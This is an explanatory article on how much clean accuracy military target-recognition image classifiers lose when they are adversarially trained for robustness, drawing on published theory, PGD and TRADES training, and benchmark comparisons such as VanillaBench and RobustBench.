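# The trade-off between clean accuracy and robust accuracy in military AI requirements

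## Two measures of a target-recognition model

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are two ways of scoring a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a stated attack may alter each input within a stated limit. Developers can raise robust accuracy by training a model on inputs altered to fool it, but this usually lowers clean accuracy. Armed forces want such models to pick out vehicles, ships and missiles in sensor images, and an enemy has good reason to tamper with what the sensor detects. The buyer therefore has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robust accuracy.

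### What the model does

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects or classifies military objects in sensor data. The sensor may be a camera or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images day or night and through cloud. The software receives each image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A classifier uses that grid to compute a score for each class on its list, such as tank, lorry and missile launcher, and outputs the class with the highest score. Detection, finding the object in a wider scene, is a separate task with its own kinds of error.

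A modern classifier learns to recognise targets from examples rather than from rules written by its developers. In supervised learning, as the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes it, developers give a model many labelled examples and correct its wrong outputs until it can label new ones. An image model may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, few of which mean anything on their own, so an engineer cannot tell by inspecting them what the model will do with a slightly different picture. The guidebook lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

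In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across an image to pick up edges and textures, as the dominant design for recognizing targets in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. Armies are testing similar tools for other sensors and platforms. The US Army has tested what it calls aided target recognition with an operational unit and is adapting it for drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*.

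### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Wickramasinghe and colleagues give the usual formal definition. Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true class, $f_\theta$ for the model and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true class. The adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ is then the image that makes the loss as large as possible without straying more than $\varepsilon$ from the original:

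$$\tilde{x} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Researchers often set it at 8/255 of the brightness range. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel that started at 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the range in either direction. The attacker may change all the pixels by up to this amount at once.

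A common method for finding $\tilde{x}$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has gone over the budget, and repeats. The calculation requires access to the model's internals or to a good enough substitute for the model, and an enemy may have neither.

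Wickramasinghe and colleagues chose 8/255 because it is widely used and balances being imperceptible to humans against being strong enough for a reliable test. These reasons support a laboratory convention, but an enemy who wants a missile launcher to pass for a lorry may not care whether a human analyst would notice something odd in the image, particularly if no analyst is checking it.

### A worked example

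Suppose a buyer tests a standard model, trained in the ordinary way, and a robust model, trained against attacks, on the same 1,000 images of vehicles. The figures are invented.

| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 960 | 900 |
| Correct when an attack alters the images | 100 | 550 |
| Clean accuracy | 96% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 10% | 55% |

The clean-accuracy gap is the clean accuracy of the robust model minus that of the standard model, here −6 percentage points. Without attacks, the robust model makes 60 more mistakes per 1,000 images than the standard model, but it makes 450 fewer if the enemy attacks every image. Which model is better depends on how often attacks occur, and the buyer can calculate the attack rate at which the two models make the same number of mistakes.

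Robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, and an image that the model already gets wrong counts as wrong. The 550 images that the robust model classifies correctly under attack are therefore among the 900 it classifies correctly without one. The attack makes it misclassify the other 350, and makes the standard model misclassify 860 of its 960. Even the robust model fails on nearly half the images under attack. In this literature, "robust" means more robust than a standard model, not safe to use under attack.

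Both measures also give every mistake the same weight, so mistaking a bus for a missile launcher lowers accuracy by the same amount as mistaking one type of tank for another.

### Naming the attack

A robust accuracy without its attack and its budget means nothing. *ARMOR* has a narrow definition for this reason: accuracy against PGD under a specified budget. The results for an undefended model in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) show how far the choice of attack can move the score. The model sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a public test set with ten classes, and its clean accuracy is 92.49%. Four attacks, all with a budget of 8/255, gave these robust accuracies:

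| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| CW (Carlini–Wagner, which searches for a small change that flips the answer) | 47.17% |
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method, a single step) | 25.75% |
| PGD (many steps) | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack (a fixed set of four attacks) | 0.00% |

The model is the same in every row. A supplier who tested only with CW could truthfully report a robust accuracy of 47% for a model with no defence. A measured robust accuracy is best read as an upper bound, because a stronger attack within the same budget might succeed on more images.

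Robust accuracy depends just as much on the budget. A larger $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker change the image more, so the same model scores the same or lower against the best possible attack. Public benchmarks use different budgets. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of published robust models, uses a budget of 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 but 4 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Robust accuracies on the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

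### Attack and natural degradation

Most of what makes a target-recognition model less accurate in the field happens without enemy action. In the chapter *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists heavy rain and fog, dirt on the sensor, slow changes in the landscape and updates to the sensor's software. A model trained without images taken in freezing weather will not be accurate in such weather.

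The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program that did well on images of a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an oblique angle. Its accuracy dropped to about 25%, without any attack on the system, when it received images from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. The program's confidence estimate was 90%, as Air Force Times later recounted. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the test in 2021, blamed the wrong training data.

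Robust accuracy as defined above would not have revealed that failure. A new viewing angle changes pixels by far more than 8 levels in 255, so it lies well outside the budget. Camouflage is deliberate, and the committee counts it among the ways to attack a model without breaking into a computer. But a net over a vehicle also changes some pixels by much more than 8 levels, while leaving most of the scene untouched. A model could have good robust accuracy at 8/255 and still miss the vehicle under the net.

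"Robustness" can be a broader term than "robust accuracy". In one section of their chapter, the committee members define robustness as meeting mission requirements despite hostile or natural variations in the operating environment. A supplier could satisfy a demand for "robustness" in that sense with tests in fog. Robust accuracy applies only to deliberate alteration within a budget.

### Why two measures are awkward for a buyer

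A US military requirement traditionally gives two values for a performance measure: the threshold, which is the minimum acceptable value, and the objective, which is the desired value. A key performance parameter (KPP) is a measure that the requirement treats as essential. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence acquisition, calls the range between threshold and objective the trade space, within which a programme can give up some performance to save money or time. These definitions come from the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). In the memorandum *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, the Pentagon's leaders have since ordered the department to dismantle JCIDS, but it still has to decide how much performance is enough.

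Setting a threshold can be simple for a single measure, but it is harder for two that trade off against each other, as the invented models show. If the buyer requires only 95% clean accuracy, the standard model passes, even though its robust accuracy is 10%. If the buyer requires only 50% robust accuracy, the robust model passes, even though it makes more mistakes than the standard model when there is no attack. If the buyer sets both thresholds, each model fails one of them, so neither qualifies.

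Military buyers are used to trade-offs, such as heavier armour making a vehicle slower. The National Academies committee gives an example from machine learning, between precision, the share of the software's alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real targets that it finds. A weapon about to fire may need high precision, while recall may matter more for surveillance. Developers can often shift that balance in a finished model by changing the score at which it raises an alarm, but the balance between clean and robust accuracy depends largely on training, so a buyer who changes their mind may need a new model.

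The harder problem is deciding which accuracy values to require. AcqNotes describes a threshold as a value considered achievable with the available money, time and technology at low to moderate risk. Setting thresholds for both clean and robust accuracy therefore requires knowing which pairs of values a model can reach together on the given sensor and targets. The Defense Department's guidebook says a requirement should be testable in practice as well as in principle, so testers also need an agreed attack to run.

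### What the National Academies told the Air Force

In 2023 the Air Force's advisers told it that nobody had this knowledge. Their report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which the Air Force paid for, includes the chapter on operational risks. The National Academies announced the report on 7 September in a news release by Blatt (2023), *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development*.

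In Finding 5-2 of the report, the committee observed that performance often appears to go down as robustness to attack improves. It added that the field did not understand this trade-off even on benchmark datasets, and that those datasets were inadequate for simulating attacks in operations. It also warned that defences prepared against known attacks do not work against novel ones. The finding is worded cautiously ("it appears", "often") and gives no numbers. It is an expert judgement about the state of research, and the committee did not measure the loss in performance.

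In Recommendation 5-1, the committee advised the Air Force to fund research on the trade-off between resilience to attack and performance under operational conditions, covering both known and novel attacks. It wanted the Air Force to measure how much performance it might lose for a given gain in robustness. It also wanted the research to cover ways of keeping a fielded system working during an attack, including direct human intervention.

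In Finding 5-1, however, the committee noted that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. Basic PGD is such an attack. If the enemy cannot get at the model, robust accuracy measured with PGD is too pessimistic, and a buyer who gives up clean accuracy to improve it may be guarding against an attack that will not happen. A few pages later, the committee added that an attack built on a model the enemy can reach may also work on one it cannot, a property called transferability. How far the PGD figure overstates the danger therefore depends on how well attacks transfer to the model in service.

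Research on public benchmarks has progressed since 2023. *VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of robust models with that of standard ones, so the size of the loss has now been measured on those test sets. Its cause is still disputed. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes the trade-off as inherent to the usual training method but also cites theoretical work that casts doubt on whether robustness must reduce accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

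By October 2026, no Air Force reply to the National Academies' Recommendation 5-1 had appeared in open sources, nor had any Air Force measurement of the trade-off. FedTech (2025) reported that the service intended to publish an AI policy directive and, in early 2026, a manual on AI risk management, but did not present either as a response to the recommendation. The lack of public results is only weak evidence that nobody has done the work. The National Academies committee advised keeping research on detecting and countering attacks on AI models at an appropriate level of classification, since an adversary's models may have the same weaknesses, and an Air Force programme that followed this advice might publish little.

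## How adversarial training works and why it can lower clean accuracy

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, to minimize its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training does the same with images that an attack has first altered. Researchers disagree about why this usually lowers clean accuracy. The cause matters to a buyer because a supplier can collect more data or improve a training method, but cannot overcome a limit that holds for every possible classifier.

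### The min-max objective

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, write the aim of adversarial training as one problem nested inside another. In the notation of the previous section:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the search for an adversarial example, and the subscript $\infty$ means that the budget $\varepsilon$ applies to each pixel separately. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average, written $\mathbb{E}$, of these worst-case losses. Ordinary training leaves out the inner maximum and uses the loss on $x$ itself.

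The true class $y$ stays the same however the attack alters the image, on the assumption that no change within the budget would turn a picture of a lorry into a picture of a launcher. The model must therefore classify every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ correctly, which is much harder than classifying $x$ correctly.

### One training step

Developers cannot solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with PGD. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give typical settings for CIFAR-10: batches of 128 images, $K = 10$ rounds of PGD, a budget of 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255), and shifts of 0.007 per round. With those settings, one step of adversarial training goes like this:

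1. Take a batch of 128 labelled images from the training set.
2. Add a small random change to each image as a starting point.
3. Run ten rounds of PGD, shifting every pixel by 0.007 per round and keeping it within 0.031 of its original value.
4. Compute the model's loss on the altered batch, using the true classes.
5. Calculate how each weight affects that loss, and move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

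The developer then discards the altered images and attacks the updated model with the next batch, so the model always trains against its current weaknesses. Ten shifts of 0.007 add up to more than twice the budget, so a pixel's value can reach its limit and then change direction. The ten rounds also account for most of the extra computation.

A single round of search takes less computation, but the model may then learn to resist only that search. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how robust accuracy against PGD, a multi-step attack, can fall to nearly 0% within a few passes through the data, while accuracy against the single-step attack rises sharply. One of the paper's models, trained at 8/255, stayed accurate against single-step alterations of 6/255 but did badly against smaller ones of 2/255.

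The loss in step 4 uses no unaltered images, which may contribute to the drop in clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) left half of each batch unaltered and found that the trade-off remained. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, still well short of the standard model's 92.2%, and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

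### TRADES and its weight β

Zhang and colleagues designed a training method, TRADES, that makes the balance an explicit setting. They call the share of images that a model gets right only until an attack alters them the boundary error, because these images lie within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary where the model's answer changes. Adding the clean error, the share it gets wrong anyway, gives the robust error:

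$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

For the invented robust model in the previous section, this is 45% = 10% + 35%. For the invented standard model it is 90% = 4% + 86%. Ordinary training works only on the clean error. TRADES has a term for each:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')) \Big]$$

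The left term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The right term is a penalty that grows as the model's output for the altered image moves away from its output for the original. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets the strength of the penalty. PGD now searches for the altered image that maximises this penalty. Because the penalty does not involve the true class, developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

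At $\beta = 0$ the method is ordinary training. At a very large $\beta$ the penalty dominates, and a model can reduce it to zero by giving every input the same answer. Zhang and colleagues illustrate both extremes with inputs on a line divided into segments of width $\varepsilon$ that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, because the attacker can push any input into the next segment. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50% on both.

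They also trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 rounds of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, going from 0.1 to 5 reduces clean accuracy by about a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

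If the buyer expresses no preference about the balance between clean and robust accuracy, the developer will choose $\beta$. Writing a value of $\beta$ into a contract would be a mistake, because the same value gives different accuracies on different images. $\beta$ also weights two training losses, not the accuracies themselves, so $\beta = 5$ does not mean that robust accuracy counts five times as much as clean accuracy.

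### The case that the conflict is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial problem in which no classifier can score highly on both measures, whatever its design and however much data it learns from. The class $y$ is either +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

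Each weak feature is a random number whose mean is shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the true class. With $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But averaging 10,000 of them cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. If the strong feature is right only 95% of the time ($p = 0.95$), a standard model does best on clean inputs by relying on the weak features.

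An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06, twice $\eta$, can make each weak feature lean away from the true class by 0.03 instead of towards it. The average of the weak features is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that against an attacker with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

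$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% means $\delta = 0.01$, so robust accuracy is at most 19%.

Counting 100 inputs shows where the 19 comes from. In 5 of them the strong feature is wrong, and only the weak features point to the true class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most one mistake, so it must follow the weak features on at least 4 of those 5. The attacker then reverses the weak features of all 100 inputs. The 95 inputs with a correct strong feature now look like inputs from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier still follows the weak features on at least four-fifths of these, which now gives the wrong answer, so it gets at most a fifth of the 95 right, or 19. In the other 5 inputs, every feature now points to the wrong class.

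The cap on robust accuracy rises quickly as the required clean accuracy falls. It is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95%, which a classifier reaches by using the strong feature alone. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers the cap by 76 points. The cap also depends on how often the strong feature is right. If it is right 99% of the time, a classifier can have 99% clean and robust accuracy, but if it is right only 80% of the time, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 4% robust accuracy.

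Experiments on real images give decent evidence that models use weak features. Tsipras and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier put weight on pixels that were barely related to the answer, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to any pixel below a certain strength. When they let a standard classifier use more and more of the weak pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robust accuracy fell. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool with small alterations. These results don't show that models have to use weak features, and nobody can measure $p$ and $\eta$ in a real dataset to calculate its cap.

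The same mechanism may explain why attacks transfer between models. Tsipras and colleagues point out that models trained on the same kind of data will pick up the same weak features, so an attack that reverses those features in one model should work on the others.

### Too little data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) object that people recognise objects accurately and do not notice changes of 8/255, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust already exists. They conclude that the trade-off comes from learning from a limited number of examples. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated the point about people and replied that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using the brittle features that people ignore.

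Schmidt and colleagues had already shown that robust accuracy can require far more data than clean accuracy. They model two classes as clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, with the noise set so that a single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robust accuracy at a fixed budget, any learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has $d = 10{,}000$, so robust accuracy requires about 100 times as many examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. With enough examples, a simple classifier reaches 99% accuracy even under attack, so clean and robust accuracy do not conflict in this setting.

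Their experiment on CIFAR-10 fits this account. Under attack, the adversarially trained network classified its training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of new images right. It had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly, but that robustness generalized poorly. This explains why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy drops, which a buyer also wants to know.

Raghunathan and colleagues explain the drop with a small example. Suppose a model must learn two weights whose true values are 1 and 0. With no data, a training method that keeps weights as small as possible sets both to 0. Now add a correct example which shows only that the weights sum to 1. The method splits the sum evenly and sets both to 0.5. This reduces the error in the first weight from 1 to 0.5, but raises the error in the second from 0 to 0.5. If the second weight matters more than three times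 as much on everyday inputs, the model performs worse on them, even though the added example was correct. Altered training images can do the same kind of damage. Their labels are correct, but they push the model towards fitting fine local detail at the expense of the broad pattern. With enough examples, the model would learn both weights correctly and the damage would disappear.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the clean-accuracy gap shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Another remedy is robust self-training, in which a standard model labels a large stock of unlabelled images and a new model then trains adversarially on both sets of images. For a simple linear problem, a proof shows that this eliminates the trade-off, given unlimited unlabelled data. With 500,000 unlabelled images added to CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard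 model given the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, still 4.6 points higher.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, show that more training data does not always narrow the gap between the robust and the standard model. They also study two clouds of points, and compare the budget $\varepsilon$ with the signal $\mu$, the distance of each class's average from zero in each feature. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\mu$, the gap first widens as data is added and later closes. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\mu$, the gap keeps widening towards a fixed limit. The widening phase gets longer as the budget approaches the signal. In an example with noise at twice the signal, the gap grows up to at least 6 training examples when the budget is half the signal, and up to at least 18 when it is nine-tenths. They measure the gap in loss rather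 than accuracy, and their classifier is much simpler than a neural network, so the numbers do not carry over to images. The comparison between budget and signal probably does, because it is also central to the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, in which a feature is of little use for robustness if the attacker can shift it by more than its signal.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on small training sets sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as the sets grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy shrank with more data. Chen and colleagues' analysis may help reconcile these results. In it, the gap between standard and adversarially trained models widens and then closes as data is added, so an experiment could show either trend depending on the size of the training set it starts with. The analysis would not explain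 the early improvement, because in it the adversarially trained model never does better than the standard one.

### Well-separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, attribute the trade-off to the training methods. They call a dataset $r$-separated if any two images from different classes differ by at least $2r$ in some pixel. For such data they construct a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to a budget of $r$. It measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to $r$ cannot bring the image closer to a different class than to its own.

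Yang and colleagues measured the separation between classes in real datasets. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 apart, or about 54 brightness levels out of 255, and a budget of 8 levels requires a separation of only 16. In Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of photographed digits, the classes are separated by about 24 levels once three faulty images are removed. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues does not describe such data. The classes in that theorem's artificial problem overlap because the weak features vary without limit, whereas the benchmark classes appear not to overlap.

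There are two reasons to be careful here. Constructing the ideal classifier requires knowledge of every possible image of every class, so its existence is little evidence that anyone can learn it from a finite training set. The separation test is also easy to pass, because a large difference in any one pixel is enough. Even two photographs of the same lorry taken a minute apart would usually pass. Tsipras and colleagues also accept that a perfect classifier may exist for a given benchmark, but their point would still apply to the models people actually train if those models get their last few points of accuracy from weak features.

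The training experiments by Yang and colleagues are the more persuasive part of their work. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on new ones, a drop of 16 points, compared with 6 for the standard model. They added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. On SVHN, this raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES model with $\beta = 3$ from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both numbers improved, so the original model cannot have been at any inherent limit. The standard model still had the higher clean accuracy, 96.7%. Dropout did not always improve both accuracies. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

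### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Will more data close the gap? | Will better training close it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can reverse useful weak features | No | No, the cap applies to every classifier |
| There are too few examples | Yes, if the budget is small compared with the signal | Partly, by making use of unlabelled images |
| Classes are well separated but training misses the right classifier | It may help | Yes, in principle |

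These explanations can all be true of the same dataset. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, extra images and dropout each raised both clean and robust accuracy, so at least part of the gap was avoidable, but neither closed it. The remaining gap could be an inherent limit or a problem that nobody has solved yet, and benchmark results alone cannot show which.

Work from 2026 has not settled the question. Teymourian and colleagues refer to "a known trade-off", but they also attribute part of the loss to method, saying that many earlier methods lose clean accuracy because they restrict the model's flexibility. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) observes that the same phenomenon may have several incompatible idealised accounts, each valid under its own assumptions. This applies to the dispute over the trade-off, so a buyer has to ask which assumptions fit the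 images in question.

### Similar-looking military vehicles

Telling a tank from a lorry is probably close to the favourable case, because the overall shape is a strong feature and a change of 8 levels per pixel does not alter it. Telling one type of tank from another is less promising, because the distinguishing features, such as wheel spacing or turret shape, may be only a few pixels wide at long range or hidden behind a bank of earth. In Tsipras and colleagues' terms, $p$ falls, and a model that still scores well on clean images probably relies on faint regularities that an attacker can reverse.

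The separation results are less reassuring than they seem, because the version of ImageNet that Yang and colleagues measured merges similar classes, including 118 dog classes that become a single class, "dog". Their result therefore shows that dogs are well separated from fish, but not whether one breed is well separated from another. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* uses dogs to make the opposite point, that greater sensitivity to the differences between breeds can raise accuracy but also allow smaller alterations to fool the classifier. Two variants of the same armoured vehicle are more like two breeds than like a dog and a fish. At long range, some images of the two variants may be practically identical, in which case no classifier can label every image correctly, even without an attack.

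The data explanation probably matters too. A force may have many pictures of its own vehicles but very few of an enemy's newest launcher. Unlabelled drone footage could help in the way Raghunathan and colleagues describe, but only if the launcher appears in it and the standard model labels it correctly. That model is most likely to mislabel vehicles that look alike. An improvement in average accuracy could also hide a failure on the launcher because, as Yang and colleagues warn, errors on a class with few examples barely affect the overall score.

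A buyer can get useful evidence about the trade-off without settling the theory. A supplier can train a standard and a robust model on a quarter, a half and all of the available images and report the gap in clean accuracy each time. If the gap shrinks steadily, buying more images is a reasonable next step. If it is flat or growing, more images of the same kind may be a poor investment, although Chen and colleagues' result leaves open that the gap would start to close later. The supplier can also merge the look-alike classes and retrain both models. If most of the gap disappears, the robust model loses accuracy mainly because it is worse at telling similar vehicles apart, and the buyer can decide whether the mission needs that distinction.

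## How large the loss is on public benchmarks, and what reduces it

On four public image benchmarks, the clean accuracy of robust models has averaged 4 to 14 percentage points lower than that of standard models of the same design. Niklas Bunzel of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute for IT security, calculated this gap in *VanillaBench* in July 2026. Developers can reduce the gap with methods that raise both clean and robust accuracy, or with methods that lower robust accuracy to recover clean accuracy.

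### The average gap

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models and leave out standard ones. Bunzel points out that a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether making the model robust lowered it by 2 points or 10. He subtracted a standard model's clean accuracy from that of each of 186 robust models published from 2018 to 2024. The robust models and their robust accuracies against AutoAttack come from RobustBench, the public leaderboard of Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues.

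The models fall into four groups by dataset and budget. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For 20 of the CIFAR-10 models, the budget limits the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. The square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives about 1.7 on that measure, so this budget is much tighter.

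| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to same design | Same design, exact matches only | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 overall | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
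| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

At the same perturbation budget, the gap is much larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 has many classes that look alike and only 500 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Military datasets can also have similar classes and few images of each. The ImageNet models were tested at 4/255, half the CIFAR budget, and their gap would probably be wider at 8/255.

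The averages also include defences that failed. RobustBench lists four CIFAR-10 defences with robust accuracies below 2%, and their clean accuracies of 89% to 94% make the average gap look smaller. The smallest gap among the exact matches on that test, 2.18 points, seems to belong to one of them, a network with a robust accuracy of 1.35%. At the other extreme, a model whose developers can prove its robustness mathematically has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. Bunzel's figures for the ten most robust models in each group are a better guide to current methods. On average, these models' clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best standard model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 13.1 points below on ImageNet and 21.2 points below on CIFAR-100.

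### Why the choice of reference changes the answer

The size of the gap depends on which standard model the robust one is compared with. One of the stronger CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench is a WideResNet-28-10, a common network design with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, which its developers trained with 20 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 92.44% and its robust accuracy 67.31%. Its gap could be any of these:

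| Standard reference | Clean accuracy of reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench | 94.78% | −2.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 in VanillaBench | 96.00% | −3.6 |
| Median of published standard models | 98.90% | −6.5 |
| Best published standard model | 99.50% | −7.1 |

Even the two references of the same design differ by 1.2 points, probably because their developers trained them differently.

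Comparing models of the same design comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. A comparison with the best standard model also includes the effects of differences in design, size and training data. On ImageNet the best standard model is CoCa, which was trained on images paired with text and has a clean accuracy of 91.0%, whereas 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional training data. Bunzel tried to exclude standard models with extra data by using labels from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. The best ImageNet accuracy stayed at 91.0%, so CoCa was apparently not labelled as using extra data. Much of the 17.9-point gap may therefore be unrelated to robustness. Using the median standard model instead gives a gap of 9.5 points, close to the 8.5 for models of the same design.

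A buyer needs to know how much accuracy a robust model would lose compared with the standard model it would otherwise field. If a drone's computer can run only a small network, the gap to the best standard model is irrelevant. But if the buyer could field that model and nobody has made a robust version of it, the relevant loss is the full gap between it and the available robust model.

Bunzel found a standard model of exactly the same design for only 90 of the 186 robust models. He used a related design for another 94, and two have no match. Leaving out the approximate matches slightly widens the gap on CIFAR-10 but narrows it on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 points to 14.0. The narrowing seems to be partly because Bunzel mistakenly compared a CIFAR-100 model, which sorts images into a hundred classes, with a reference accuracy from CIFAR-10, which has only ten. He puts the model's clean accuracy of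 75.13% at 20.21 points below its reference, which implies a reference of 95.34%. That is exactly the accuracy he gives for the same substitute design on CIFAR-10, and almost 15 points above the median reference for CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point gap is therefore more reliable, although it comes from only ten models.

All the ImageNet matches are exact. However, for standard models from torchvision, a widely used software library, Bunzel chose the original training recipes over newer, improved ones, so a buyer comparing against a standard model trained today would probably find a wider gap. Some figure captions in VanillaBench also contradict its tables, and the tables are the safer source. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the average in the table is 87.49%.

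### The strongest published models

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated for each. AutoAttack supplies a starting figure, and outside researchers can submit results from adaptive attacks designed for a particular model. In April 2026 the leading entries still dated from 2023 and 2024. The ImageNet row comes from VanillaBench, which uses AutoAttack alone.

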